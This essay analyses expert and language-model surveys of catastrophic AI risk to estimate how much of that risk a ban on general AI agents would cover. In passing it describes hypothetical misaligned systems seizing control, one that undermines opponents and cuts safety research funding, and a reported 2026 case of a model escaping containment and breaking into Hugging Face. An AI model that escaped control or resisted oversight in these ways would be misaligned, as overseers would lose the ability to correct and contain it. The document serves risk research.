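Narrow AI could produce all of these except most of the resistance. Clarke imagines an automated police service that tries to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might protect people better if they don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could divide its opponents, undermine their leaders and cut funding for research into better systems.

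The question is whether the other obstacles could last forever without resistance from the systems. Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, expects permanent failure mainly because of dependence and resistance, and thinks the other obstacles matter less. Dependence makes a system hard to remove, but people may still be able to improve it. For instance, YouTube first recommended whatever got the most clicks and later changed its algorithm to learn from human feedback. On this view, most of the permanent harm needs general agents.

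In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo read Christiano's scenario as being about narrow AI, but withdrew that part after Christiano objected that he hadn't intended it that way. Christiano was concerned about inhuman reasoning that can steer the future, and he accepted that he was talking about agents if all such machinery counts as agentic. His reply clarifies whether the systems are agents more than whether they are general. Thousands of narrow agents might run an economy together, and the ban would cover them only if they collectively formed a general system.

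Another commenter on Clarke's post, Vanessa Kosoy, expects developers to move from narrow services to general planners because long-term planning brings large economic and military gains. She may well be right about what would happen without regulation, but a narrow-only regime would forbid this step, so her prediction doesn't cover what could go wrong under the ban.

The survey's wording makes narrow AI more relevant to the easily-measured-goals scenario than it is in Christiano's essay. Christiano thinks a world of badly chosen measures could suddenly turn into one where influence-seeking systems take over. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to exclude such cases, so the scenario's 15 to 18% is for worlds in which no AI system seizes control outright. I guess more than half of that risk still needs general agents, but nobody has estimated that share.

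### War, misuse and "other"

The remaining half of the risk is harder to assign. A country might start a war because a rival was about to build general AI first, or because narrow AI had made its nuclear submarines easy to find. A ban on general agents would cover the first war but not the second.

"Other" is the largest category and the least informative. Some respondents described their scenarios, but most of these had no public write-up. At least a few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios. Counting them with those three would raise the narrow-only regime's coverage above 50%, even if it covered none of the risk from war or misuse.

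A narrow-only regime would not cover part of the risk in "other" and could increase it. The survey's definition of a catastrophe due to AI included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. In the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned general AI would have prevented, if anyone had built one. One of the three researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but doubted that most respondents had thought of them. Such a case would have a dependence below zero in the coverage formula, because a narrow-only regime would forbid the system that might have prevented the war.

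The table gives the range of results when negative cases are left out. In it, superintelligence and influence-seeking together get 32 points, easily measured goals get 18, war and misuse together get 25, and "other" gets 25. These figures are close to the published means, although the one for war and misuse is somewhat low. The published means add up to between 100% and 115%, probably because people skipped scenarios and the scenarios overlap.

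| Dependence of easily measured goals | Coverage if war, misuse and "other" have dependence 0 | Coverage if they have dependence 0.5 | Coverage if they have dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 57% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 66% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The assumption about war, misuse and "other" affects 50 points of the estimate, while the argument over easily measured goals affects at most 18. The survey has no data on that assumption.

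### Can the numbers bear this much weight?

In a 2023 comment on the survey by Clarke and colleagues, Maxime Riche matched each scenario to a field of work that would make it less likely. Riche found that work on an easier, partial version of the alignment problem would matter as much as solving the hard version, and that improving cooperation would matter half as much.

Clarke doubted that the results could support such conclusions. The respondents had been very uncertain, and the scenarios overlapped. Fields of work also did not match scenarios one to one, since better cooperation could reduce the risk of both war and misalignment. Clarke thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful than comparing whole fields.

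Riche replied that uncertainty is no reason to discard the survey unless more reliable information exists elsewhere, and that the misalignment scenarios seemed to overlap little with war or misuse. For estimating coverage, I think Riche is right about the overlap. The superintelligence and influence-seeking scenarios both need general agents, so it matters little which one a takeover is counted under, and the boundary with war and misuse is clearer. But Clarke's point about matching applies to a ban as much as to a field of research. A ban on general agents could make some wars less likely, for example by ending a race to build them. Dependence is meant to account for this effect, but the survey had no question about it. The 50% for misalignment is therefore a rough report of what these researchers believed, while the higher figures in the table also rest on assumptions the researchers were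 never asked about.

### Rob Bensinger's survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. The other asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

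The answers on insufficient research and unintended behaviour overlap, because a catastrophe counts under both if too little research leads to an AI system that behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Some respondents gave unintended behaviour the higher probability because developers might ignore good research. Another gave insufficient research the higher probability, reasoning that a truly massive research effort might also fix coordination failures, including some that could lead to nuclear war.

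The question about unintended behaviour comes closer to misalignment, but it is too broad to measure the risk from general agents. One respondent who answered 50% explained that this included worlds where nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI, so the systems are too weak to deliver what people want. On a narrower reading, the same person's answer was about 15%.

Turning the 30% into a share would also require a total, and Bensinger didn't ask for one. The total from the other survey won't do. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives it as a median of about 10%, which would make misalignment three times as large as all AI risk put together. (The post also treats this 10% as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction, but it includes war, misuse and disasters that people survive.)

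The two surveys reached different people. Of the respondents who gave an affiliation, about 19% in Bensinger's survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with about 2% in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. The institute's staff gave a median answer of 70% on unintended behaviour in Bensinger's survey. Their larger share can't fully explain the difference in results, because Bensinger's median only falls to 26% without them and the people who gave no affiliation. The answer format may also have mattered. Clarke and colleagues offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers look more normal.

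### Later surveys

No later survey of AI safety researchers seems to have divided the risk between scenarios, and Clarke noted in 2022 that surveys of the wider AI field don't cover scenarios in detail. The best direct evidence therefore dates from more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when general agents were still hypothetical.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) asked 59 people for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median was 25%. It also asked which risks should get more resources, but not how much each risk contributed to that probability. The answers about resources don't show how large respondents thought each risk was, because a person may want more resources for a small risk that others neglect. One respondent said they based their scores mainly on how neglected each risk was.

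## Can the share be read off the large surveys of AI researchers?

Clarke and colleagues had 75 respondents, all invited because they worked in AI safety or governance, while surveys of AI researchers in general reach thousands. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace. It ran nearly the same survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 each. It got 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

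AI Impacts did not ask anyone to split the risk between causes. It asked one group about the risk from AI as a whole and another about the risk from losing control of AI, so dividing the second answer by the first would combine answers from different groups.

### A part larger than the whole

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first was about the chance that future AI advances would cause this. The second was about the chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause it. The third was the same as the first, but limited to 100 years. Each respondent saw only one version, picked at random.

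| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Respondents who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Human extinction from loss of control over AI is one form of human extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Dividing the medians would put loss of control's share of the risk at 200%, and dividing the means would put it at 120%.

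No respondent saw both versions, so none was inconsistent. It is also unlikely that the more worried people happened to get the second version. Based on the published standard deviations, the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tries. The 2022 wave had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%. So the wording must have changed the answers. Perhaps naming a route to disaster gives people something to picture, while people asked only about "future AI advances" have to think of the routes themselves.

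This makes it impossible to recover the share. Suppose respondents think all of the risk comes from loss of control. Then the specific wording raised the mean by 3.2 points, from 16.2% to 19.4%. If they think half of it does, the wording raised the mean by 11.3 points, from 8.1% to 19.4%. The published figures are equally consistent with both possibilities. They are also consistent with the specific wording having no effect and the general wording making people forget some of the risk.

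Dividing the mean for the 100-year version by the general mean has the same defects as the calculation that gave 120%, since it also compares separate groups who read different wording. Yet the result, 89%, looks reasonable as the share of the risk that falls within a century. If the mean for loss of control had been 13%, its share would have been 80%, and readers would have had no obvious reason to object.

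In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace draws a more careful conclusion from the three versions of the question. The risk within a century, or from one cause, can't exceed the overall risk, and all three medians are 5% or higher, so the typical researcher must put the overall risk at 5% or more. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning applied only to the question about control would put the overall risk at 10% or more, and the people who answered the overall question gave a median of 5%.

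Grace acknowledges that it is also unclear which outcomes the respondents imagined, and suspects that "extinction" and "disempowerment" bring different causes to mind. Some respondents might count a permanent dictatorship run with AI as disempowerment, while others might not. "Human inability to control" AI is also broader than misalignment, since a respondent could reasonably include a government's failure to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists.

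The answers do contain some information about coverage. About half of the researchers who got the second version gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. This makes it unlikely that researchers consider loss of control a negligible part of the existential risk, but we can't tell from the survey whether they consider it a third of that risk or nine tenths.

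### The question about general AI

Another question in the 2023 survey comes closer to what a narrow-only regime would forbid. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

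Machines that can do every task are general by definition, and people would very likely use them as agents, so this seems to sort the risk by technology instead of by cause. If such machines are nearly certain to arrive eventually, they account for 9 of the 16.2 points in the general question, which would make coverage 56%. Using the medians gives 5 out of 5, or 100%.

Neither number can be trusted. The 9% should include extremely bad outcomes that are less bad than extinction, and it is conditional on the most dangerous technology existing. Anyone who thinks extinction-level risk comes mainly from general AI should therefore have answered at least as high on the 9% question as on the 16.2% question. The format probably explains much of the drop, because the 9% question made respondents divide their probability among five outcomes, while the 16.2% question asked for a single number that they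 could raise without lowering another.

A researcher could improve this comparison a little by calculating the ratio for each person. Nearly every respondent answered both the question about high-level machine intelligence and one of the three about extinction, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised data. Individual ratios would remove the problem with separate groups but not the problem with formats.

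### How far wording moves the answers

Other parts of the survey show even larger effects. The respondents' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for machines that can do every occupation is 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The forecast for tasks also depended on the question's format, reaching 50% after 17 years when respondents named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and after 34 years when they gave the chance for a fixed year.

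Grace and colleagues also cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, partly because those who had thought more about the subject gave slightly higher numbers.

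In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered almost the same question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, while the researchers' median was 5%. The paper lists several likely reasons for the gap: the audience chose to come, the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development to the question, the answers were in bands, and AI had advanced for more than two years. Because these all changed at once, nobody can say how much of the gap was due to the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects and respondent selection among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

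Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a more basic objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argues that just asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts has good answers to a related complaint, that worried people were more likely to take part. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. But Dietterich's objection is about how the wording affects people who are already taking part, and the survey's own evidence partly supports him.

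A question's wording distorts the coverage estimate when it raises a person's estimate for one cause and leaves the others alone, as the question about control seems to have done. Wording that makes AI sound dangerous in general would affect coverage little. If it doubled a person's estimates for misalignment, misuse and everything else, the shares would stay the same.

### Ratings of concern

AI Impacts also gave 1,345 of the 2023 respondents a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the most people answering "substantial" or "extreme":

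- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worse economic inequality (71%)

Two of the eleven scenarios on the list describe misalignment. In one, a powerful system whose goals are not set right causes a catastrophe. In the other, systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. The journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) places them seventh and tenth, though more than 30% of respondents considered each a substantial or extreme concern.

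If this list is read as a ranking of risks, it puts misuse above misalignment, whereas the same survey's questions about extinction suggested the opposite. The ratings measure too little for the two results to conflict. Respondents could rate any number of scenarios as extreme concerns, and the scenarios had no common threshold of harm. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't distinguish between the two. Someone who is sure that deepfakes will spread and gives an engineered pandemic a 2% chance could sensibly rate both as extreme concerns.

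### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has since published its fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents answered in 2024, and there were fewer of them than the 2,778 of the year before. The shift towards earlier dates continues a trend. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the date by which researchers gave even odds to machines outperforming people at every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047.

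If general agents arrive earlier, a narrow-only regime could cover more of the risk over any fixed period, because the agents would have more of that period in which to cause a catastrophe. The summary of the fourth wave doesn't break the risk down by cause, so it doesn't show whether respondents agree.

A survey from autumn 2026 suggests that AI researchers have become more alarmed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those who answered want to slow or stop frontier AI development. In the 2023 wave, about 35% said that slower progress would make them feel most optimistic, although that was a different question. Researchers could want to slow down because they fear a takeover, a pandemic or mass unemployment, so the result does little to show how much of the risk a narrow-only regime would cover.

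### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

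No single worry dominated. Malicious use was named most often, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the impact on jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, such as a rogue AI taking over. In the Responsible AI UK article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this a corrective to the media hype.

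The 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' 5%. Every researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, and nearly all of them could still name something else as their greatest worry, because they expect fake videos and lost jobs this year.

The 3% also does not measure a share of the risk. Suppose 100 researchers all think that 60% of catastrophic risk comes from malicious use and 40% from misalignment. If they can name only one concern, all 100 will name malicious use, and misalignment will score zero. People may also name a concern for reasons other than its probability and harm, such as feeling responsible for it, thinking that others neglect it, or having read about it recently. In a study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity.

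The survey's categories also differ from the ones used here. Its "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use, which includes honest mistakes, so only "malicious use" resembles misuse as defined here. Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific case, and that it was often unclear whether they meant deliberate harm. Misalignment is spread across existential risk (3.4% of answers), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Because one answer may appear in several categories, these total at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use.

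These figures can give almost any share, depending on which categories are compared. Setting existential risk alone against malicious use and misuse gives 14%, while setting the four scattered categories against malicious use alone gives 50%. Most of the worries counted in either calculation also fall far short of a catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues don't intend their survey to predict anything. They object to treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for researchers who think the danger lies elsewhere. An open question lets respondents decide what counts as a risk. The team also cites sociological research predicting that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

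This is a good argument for using open questions to learn what researchers care about. It gives weaker support to O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, because a person can expect superintelligence and still worry more about who will own it. Grace defends asking for probabilities because governments have to guess how large the harms will be whenever they decide to speed up AI or regulate it. She would rather have the rough guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated ones of whoever makes the decision. Likewise, nobody can evaluate a ban on general agents without some view, however vague, of how much risk those agents add.

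The two teams also disagree about the quality of each other's samples. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who opened their survey. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4%, counting only the responses that O'Donovan's team analysed. AI Impacts reports 15% for its own survey, counting everyone who answered at least one question, which is about twice the 7.6%. A better sample would make the 3.4% a more accurate measure of researchers' greatest worries, but it still would not be a probability.

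### Language models asked the same question

In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, word for word. Their median estimate was 10% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The models' estimates varied far less than those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with a range of 0% to 70% for the researchers.

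Kauk also asked what the primary cause would most likely be if the outcome occurred, a question AI Impacts had not asked. The models had to choose one of the four causes in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Rogue AI, or loss of control, accounted for 88% of the answers, competitive pressure for 10%, organisational failure for 1%, and malicious use for almost none.

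At first sight, this provides the share needed to calculate coverage, and it suggests a figure of 88% or more. The prompt describes rogue AI as agents far more intelligent than humans, which a narrow-only regime would forbid. Its description of competitive pressure includes companies and armies handing control to AI, so some of that 10% would also count as misalignment under the rule that classifies a catastrophe by its last step.

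Developers trained the 241 models on much the same text, which probably includes the AI Impacts survey and a great deal of argument about it. References to surveys, experts or forecasters appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. Adding these answers to the evidence from human surveys would mostly count the human surveys again.

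One of Kauk's findings doesn't fit simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk warns that price is an imperfect measure of capability, but leaves open whether some models are starting to draw on knowledge of what they can do. Even if they are, this finding concerns the size of the risk, not its source.

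Even if the models were independent, the 88% would not be a share of the risk, because each model names only one cause. Suppose every model assigned 40% to rogue AI and 20% to each of the other three causes. Every answer would then name rogue AI, and the count would be 100%. A single-choice question overstates a cause that nearly always comes first, as misalignment does here. In the London survey, misalignment seldom came first, so the same format made it look small. The 88% probably reflects the published writing on human extinction from AI, much of which is about losing control.

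### What each kind of question can say about coverage

| Kind of question | Example | What it can say about coverage | What it can't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe from AI as a whole | AI Impacts, general version | How large the total is | Where the risk comes from |
| Probability of catastrophe from one cause, with a separate group | AI Impacts, inability to control AI | Whether people take that cause seriously | Its share of the total |
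| Rating of concern | AI Impacts, eleven scenarios | Which scenarios people would not dismiss | Whether they are likely or merely terrible |
| Greatest worry, in the respondent's own words | O'Donovan and colleagues | Which risks a fixed list might leave out | How much risk the other worries carry |
| Most likely cause, one choice | Kauk | Which cause comes first | By how much it leads |

All five kinds of question sort risk by cause at best. To measure coverage directly, a survey would have to ask each person how likely an AI catastrophe is by some date, and how likely it would be by then if nobody built general agents. If separate groups answered the two questions, the estimate for part of the risk could again exceed the estimate for all of it.

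## How do risk specialists rate misalignment against misuse and concentrated power?

Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues had a panel of 272 specialists in AI risk estimate the probability of catastrophe from each of a long list of separate causes, which the large surveys of AI researchers had never done. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists thought a catastrophe from misalignment about as likely as one from concentrated power, and a little less likely than one from weapons and cyberattacks. Simple division gives misalignment about a quarter of the risk, but the categories overlap so much that the true fraction could be far from that.

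### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and reads one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own. This process clears up some disagreements that come only from misread definitions, and it lets experts disagree with famous colleagues without doing so publicly. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

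To qualify as an expert, a person needed either two years in a relevant job (for example, at an AI laboratory or a policy institute) or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Universities employed 102 of the experts, and frontier AI companies employed only nine.

The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that Peter Slattery and colleagues had built from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. Misalignment had 125 raters, weapons and cyberattacks had 84, power centralisation had 80 and environmental harm had 34.

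For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something comparable for civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risk, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The average probabilities of catastrophe were:

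| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues state that mitigations would lower the misalignment figure by 8 points, to 9%, which implies a figure of about 17% without them. The intervals are so wide that the order of the first five rows means little.

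Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10% under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above that level: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Misalignment was no longer among them. The experts may have thought it easier to mitigate, or it may have fallen further partly because it started high, though power centralisation started slightly higher and fell by less. One expert attributed this to the organisations building AI often being the best placed to capture its benefits, which reinforces their advantage. The difference between the two is only a point or so, however, and Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations so briefly that different experts may have imagined quite different policies, though few are likely to have imagined a ban on general agents.

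### Which source does each risk belong to?

The 24 risks can be sorted roughly into the four sources by the last step before the harm:

| Source | Risks in the study |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation and surveillance; fraud and scams; attacks on AI systems |
| Accident | False information; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; overreliance; toxic content; discrimination; unequal performance across groups; loss of privacy |
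| Structural risk | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm; loss of consensus reality; loss of human agency |
| More than one source | Dangerous capabilities; multi-agent risks |
| None of the four | AI welfare |

Some of these risks could be classified differently. The study describes power centralisation as wealth and power concentrating among those who own powerful AI, which is structural, but some experts may have pictured a coup. Discrimination is mostly accidental, although one expert wrote about governments that choose systems because they discriminate. AI welfare is about harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover.

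Competitive dynamics fits the last-step rule worst. The study defines it as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, so any disaster that follows is counted under another source. The same is true of disasters that follow from governance failure.

The experts dealt with such upstream causes in opposite ways. One put a 40% chance on catastrophe from governance failure, reasoning that it leads directly to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a very low chance of causing harm because other risks on the list already covered everything it might lead to. Both approaches are reasonable, but adding up their answers would count some catastrophes twice and others once.

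### The naive share, and why it fails

One prominent misuse risk (weapons and cyberattacks, 21.0%), two prominent structural risks (power centralisation, 18.0%, and competitive dynamics, 16.6%) and misalignment (17%) add up to 72.6%. Misalignment's share of that total is 23%, and it is also 23% with the mitigated figures (9/39). If only misalignment needed general agents, a narrow-only regime would cover a little under a quarter of the risk.

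The agreement between the two scenarios makes 23% look sturdier than it is. It depends on a choice of four categories out of 24, and other choices are just as easy to defend:

| What goes into the calculation | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|
| The four risks above | 23% |
| The same four without competitive dynamics, as a cause of other risks | 30% |
| The four, with competitive dynamics counted entirely as misalignment | 46% |
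| The four plus dangerous capabilities, none of it counted as misalignment | 18% |
| The four plus dangerous capabilities, a third of it counted as misalignment | 26% |
| The four plus dangerous capabilities, all of it counted as misalignment | 41% |
| All 24 risks | Under 7% |

The last row is so low because the taxonomy has one category for misalignment and eight each for accidents and structural risk. The 24 probabilities add up to more than 250%, with 18 at 10% or more and the rest above 5%. Splitting misalignment into deception, power-seeking and self-copying would have raised its share of that sum even if no one's views about AI had changed.

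Dangerous capabilities, which the experts rated the most likely catastrophe, complicates the calculation most. The category covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons development, hacking and making copies of themselves, and its definition includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure. MIT Sloan's summary of the study adds concentrated power as a possible route. The category therefore spans all four sources, and the experts did not say how they would divide its 21.5% among them.

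In an appendix, Saeri and colleagues say they designed the taxonomy to have no overlaps, which they thought important for this kind of study. In a footnote to their results, they give a rule for separating the top two categories. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. But they acknowledge in the same footnote that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

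Even with perfectly clean definitions, two catastrophes could happen in the same five years. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 would occur, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. That missing number matters a good deal here. Suppose that one person held all four of the probabilities used above:

- If no two of the catastrophes could happen together, the chance of at least one would be 72.6%, and misalignment would feature in 23% of the catastrophic futures.
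- If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 55%, and misalignment would feature in 31%.
- If they overlapped as much as possible, so that every catastrophe came with one from weapons or cyberattacks, the chance of at least one would be 21%, and misalignment would feature in 81%.

The risks could overlap heavily. For example, in a bad enough race, a government might rush out an AI system that can design weapons and also works against its makers. Such a future would raise all four probabilities, and a ban on general agents might prevent all of it.

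Each of these four probabilities comes from the people who claimed expertise in that risk, so no one person held all four. The groups overlapped but were not the same, so the division has a milder form of the problem that spoiled the comparison between AI Impacts' separate groups.

One question went to all the experts, who picked from the full list up to three risks that worried them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Misalignment was not among the top five. This is some evidence that specialists as a whole worry more about misuse and concentrated power than about misalignment, but like the ratings of concern in the larger surveys, it mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

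### What the low threshold and short horizon do

A catastrophe in this study need not kill anyone, because losses of $100 billion were enough. The scale, which MIT FutureTech has published with the data, covers ten kinds of harm, and the experts had to go by whichever was worst. One expert complained that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, that alone would count as a catastrophe, even in an otherwise flourishing world. Others took the threshold to be $20 billion a year and thought that fraud and cyberattacks already exceeded it.

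Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". This is misleading because the experts' 21% includes purely financial disasters.

Narrow AI could cause some of those financial disasters, since neither voice cloning for fraud nor software that replaces graphic designers needs a general agent. Misalignment may rank higher if only more severe outcomes are counted. False information was among the five worst risks by average severity and misalignment was not, yet the experts thought misalignment was more likely to reach the catastrophic level, at 17% against 12.8% for false information. Whether this pattern would hold for extinction is a guess, since the study's top level covered everything from $100 billion in losses to the end of humanity.

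Power centralisation might rank higher too. The scale put permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues suggest that it may be closer to a hundred million deaths. A stricter threshold could therefore exclude fraud and layoffs but keep misalignment and concentrated power.

The five-year horizon also gives more weight to harms that have already begun. Experts' ratings of misalignment depended heavily on how soon they expected capable agents. One thought a catastrophe quite likely because, on current trends, AI models would by 2030 reliably finish software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, and people might not notice in time that the models were misaligned. Another doubted that AI tools could form their own goals yet. The 17% average hides this disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes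 for risks without historical precedents, including misalignment.

The panel gave all its answers in 2025. Shortly before Axios reported the study in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A panel answering now might well give misalignment a higher figure, but it might also give cyberattacks a higher one, so the effect on the share is unclear.

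Some of the 17% may not need general agents at all. One expert expected more harm from a growing number of narrow systems than from a single superintelligence. Each system would optimize for profit, user engagement or the smooth running of a power grid, and their many small misalignments would add up to real economic and social damage. A narrow-only regime would permit all of these systems. So it isn't safe to give misalignment a dependence of 1 at a threshold of $100 billion, though it is reasonable to do so when the outcome is a takeover.

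Dangerous capabilities can also come from either general or narrow systems. Situational awareness and political strategy suggest a general system, but one expert cited AI-enhanced drones in the Russia-Ukraine war as an existing harm, and another worried about specialised biology models.

### Responsibility as a clue to dependence

Saeri and colleagues also asked who should deal with each risk. The experts rated seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies.

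The study had a separate category for companies that build AI for one application or industry. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Developer (Specialized AI)* gives as examples Aidoc, which makes radiology software; Zest AI, which assesses borrowers; and Uptake, which predicts when machines will need maintenance. A narrow-only regime would not restrict products like these. The experts assigned these companies some responsibility, but held general-purpose developers and governance bodies most responsible overall.

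If specialists mostly blame the makers of general systems, perhaps most of the risk depends on those systems. One reason to think so, from Saeri and colleagues, is that a single general model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in that model can reduce several risks at once. An expert who commented on discrimination added that developers of specialized systems often inherit the abilities and decisions of the platform they build on. If so, some products that look narrow are general models with a narrow job, and whether a ban on general agents would cover them depends on what the underlying model can do.

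But the ratings are weak evidence that the risks depend on general agents. The experts gave a single score for whether a group ought to act, whether it can, and whether its actions contribute to the harm. Only the last has much to do with dependence. A large AI company could score 5 because it has the money and staff to fix a problem that would exist without it. General-purpose developers also scored high on nearly every risk, and the list includes unequal performance across groups, which credit-scoring and medical software can have without using a general model. The "general-purpose developer" category also covers anyone who makes general foundation models, including models that only answer questions, which a narrow-only regime would allow.

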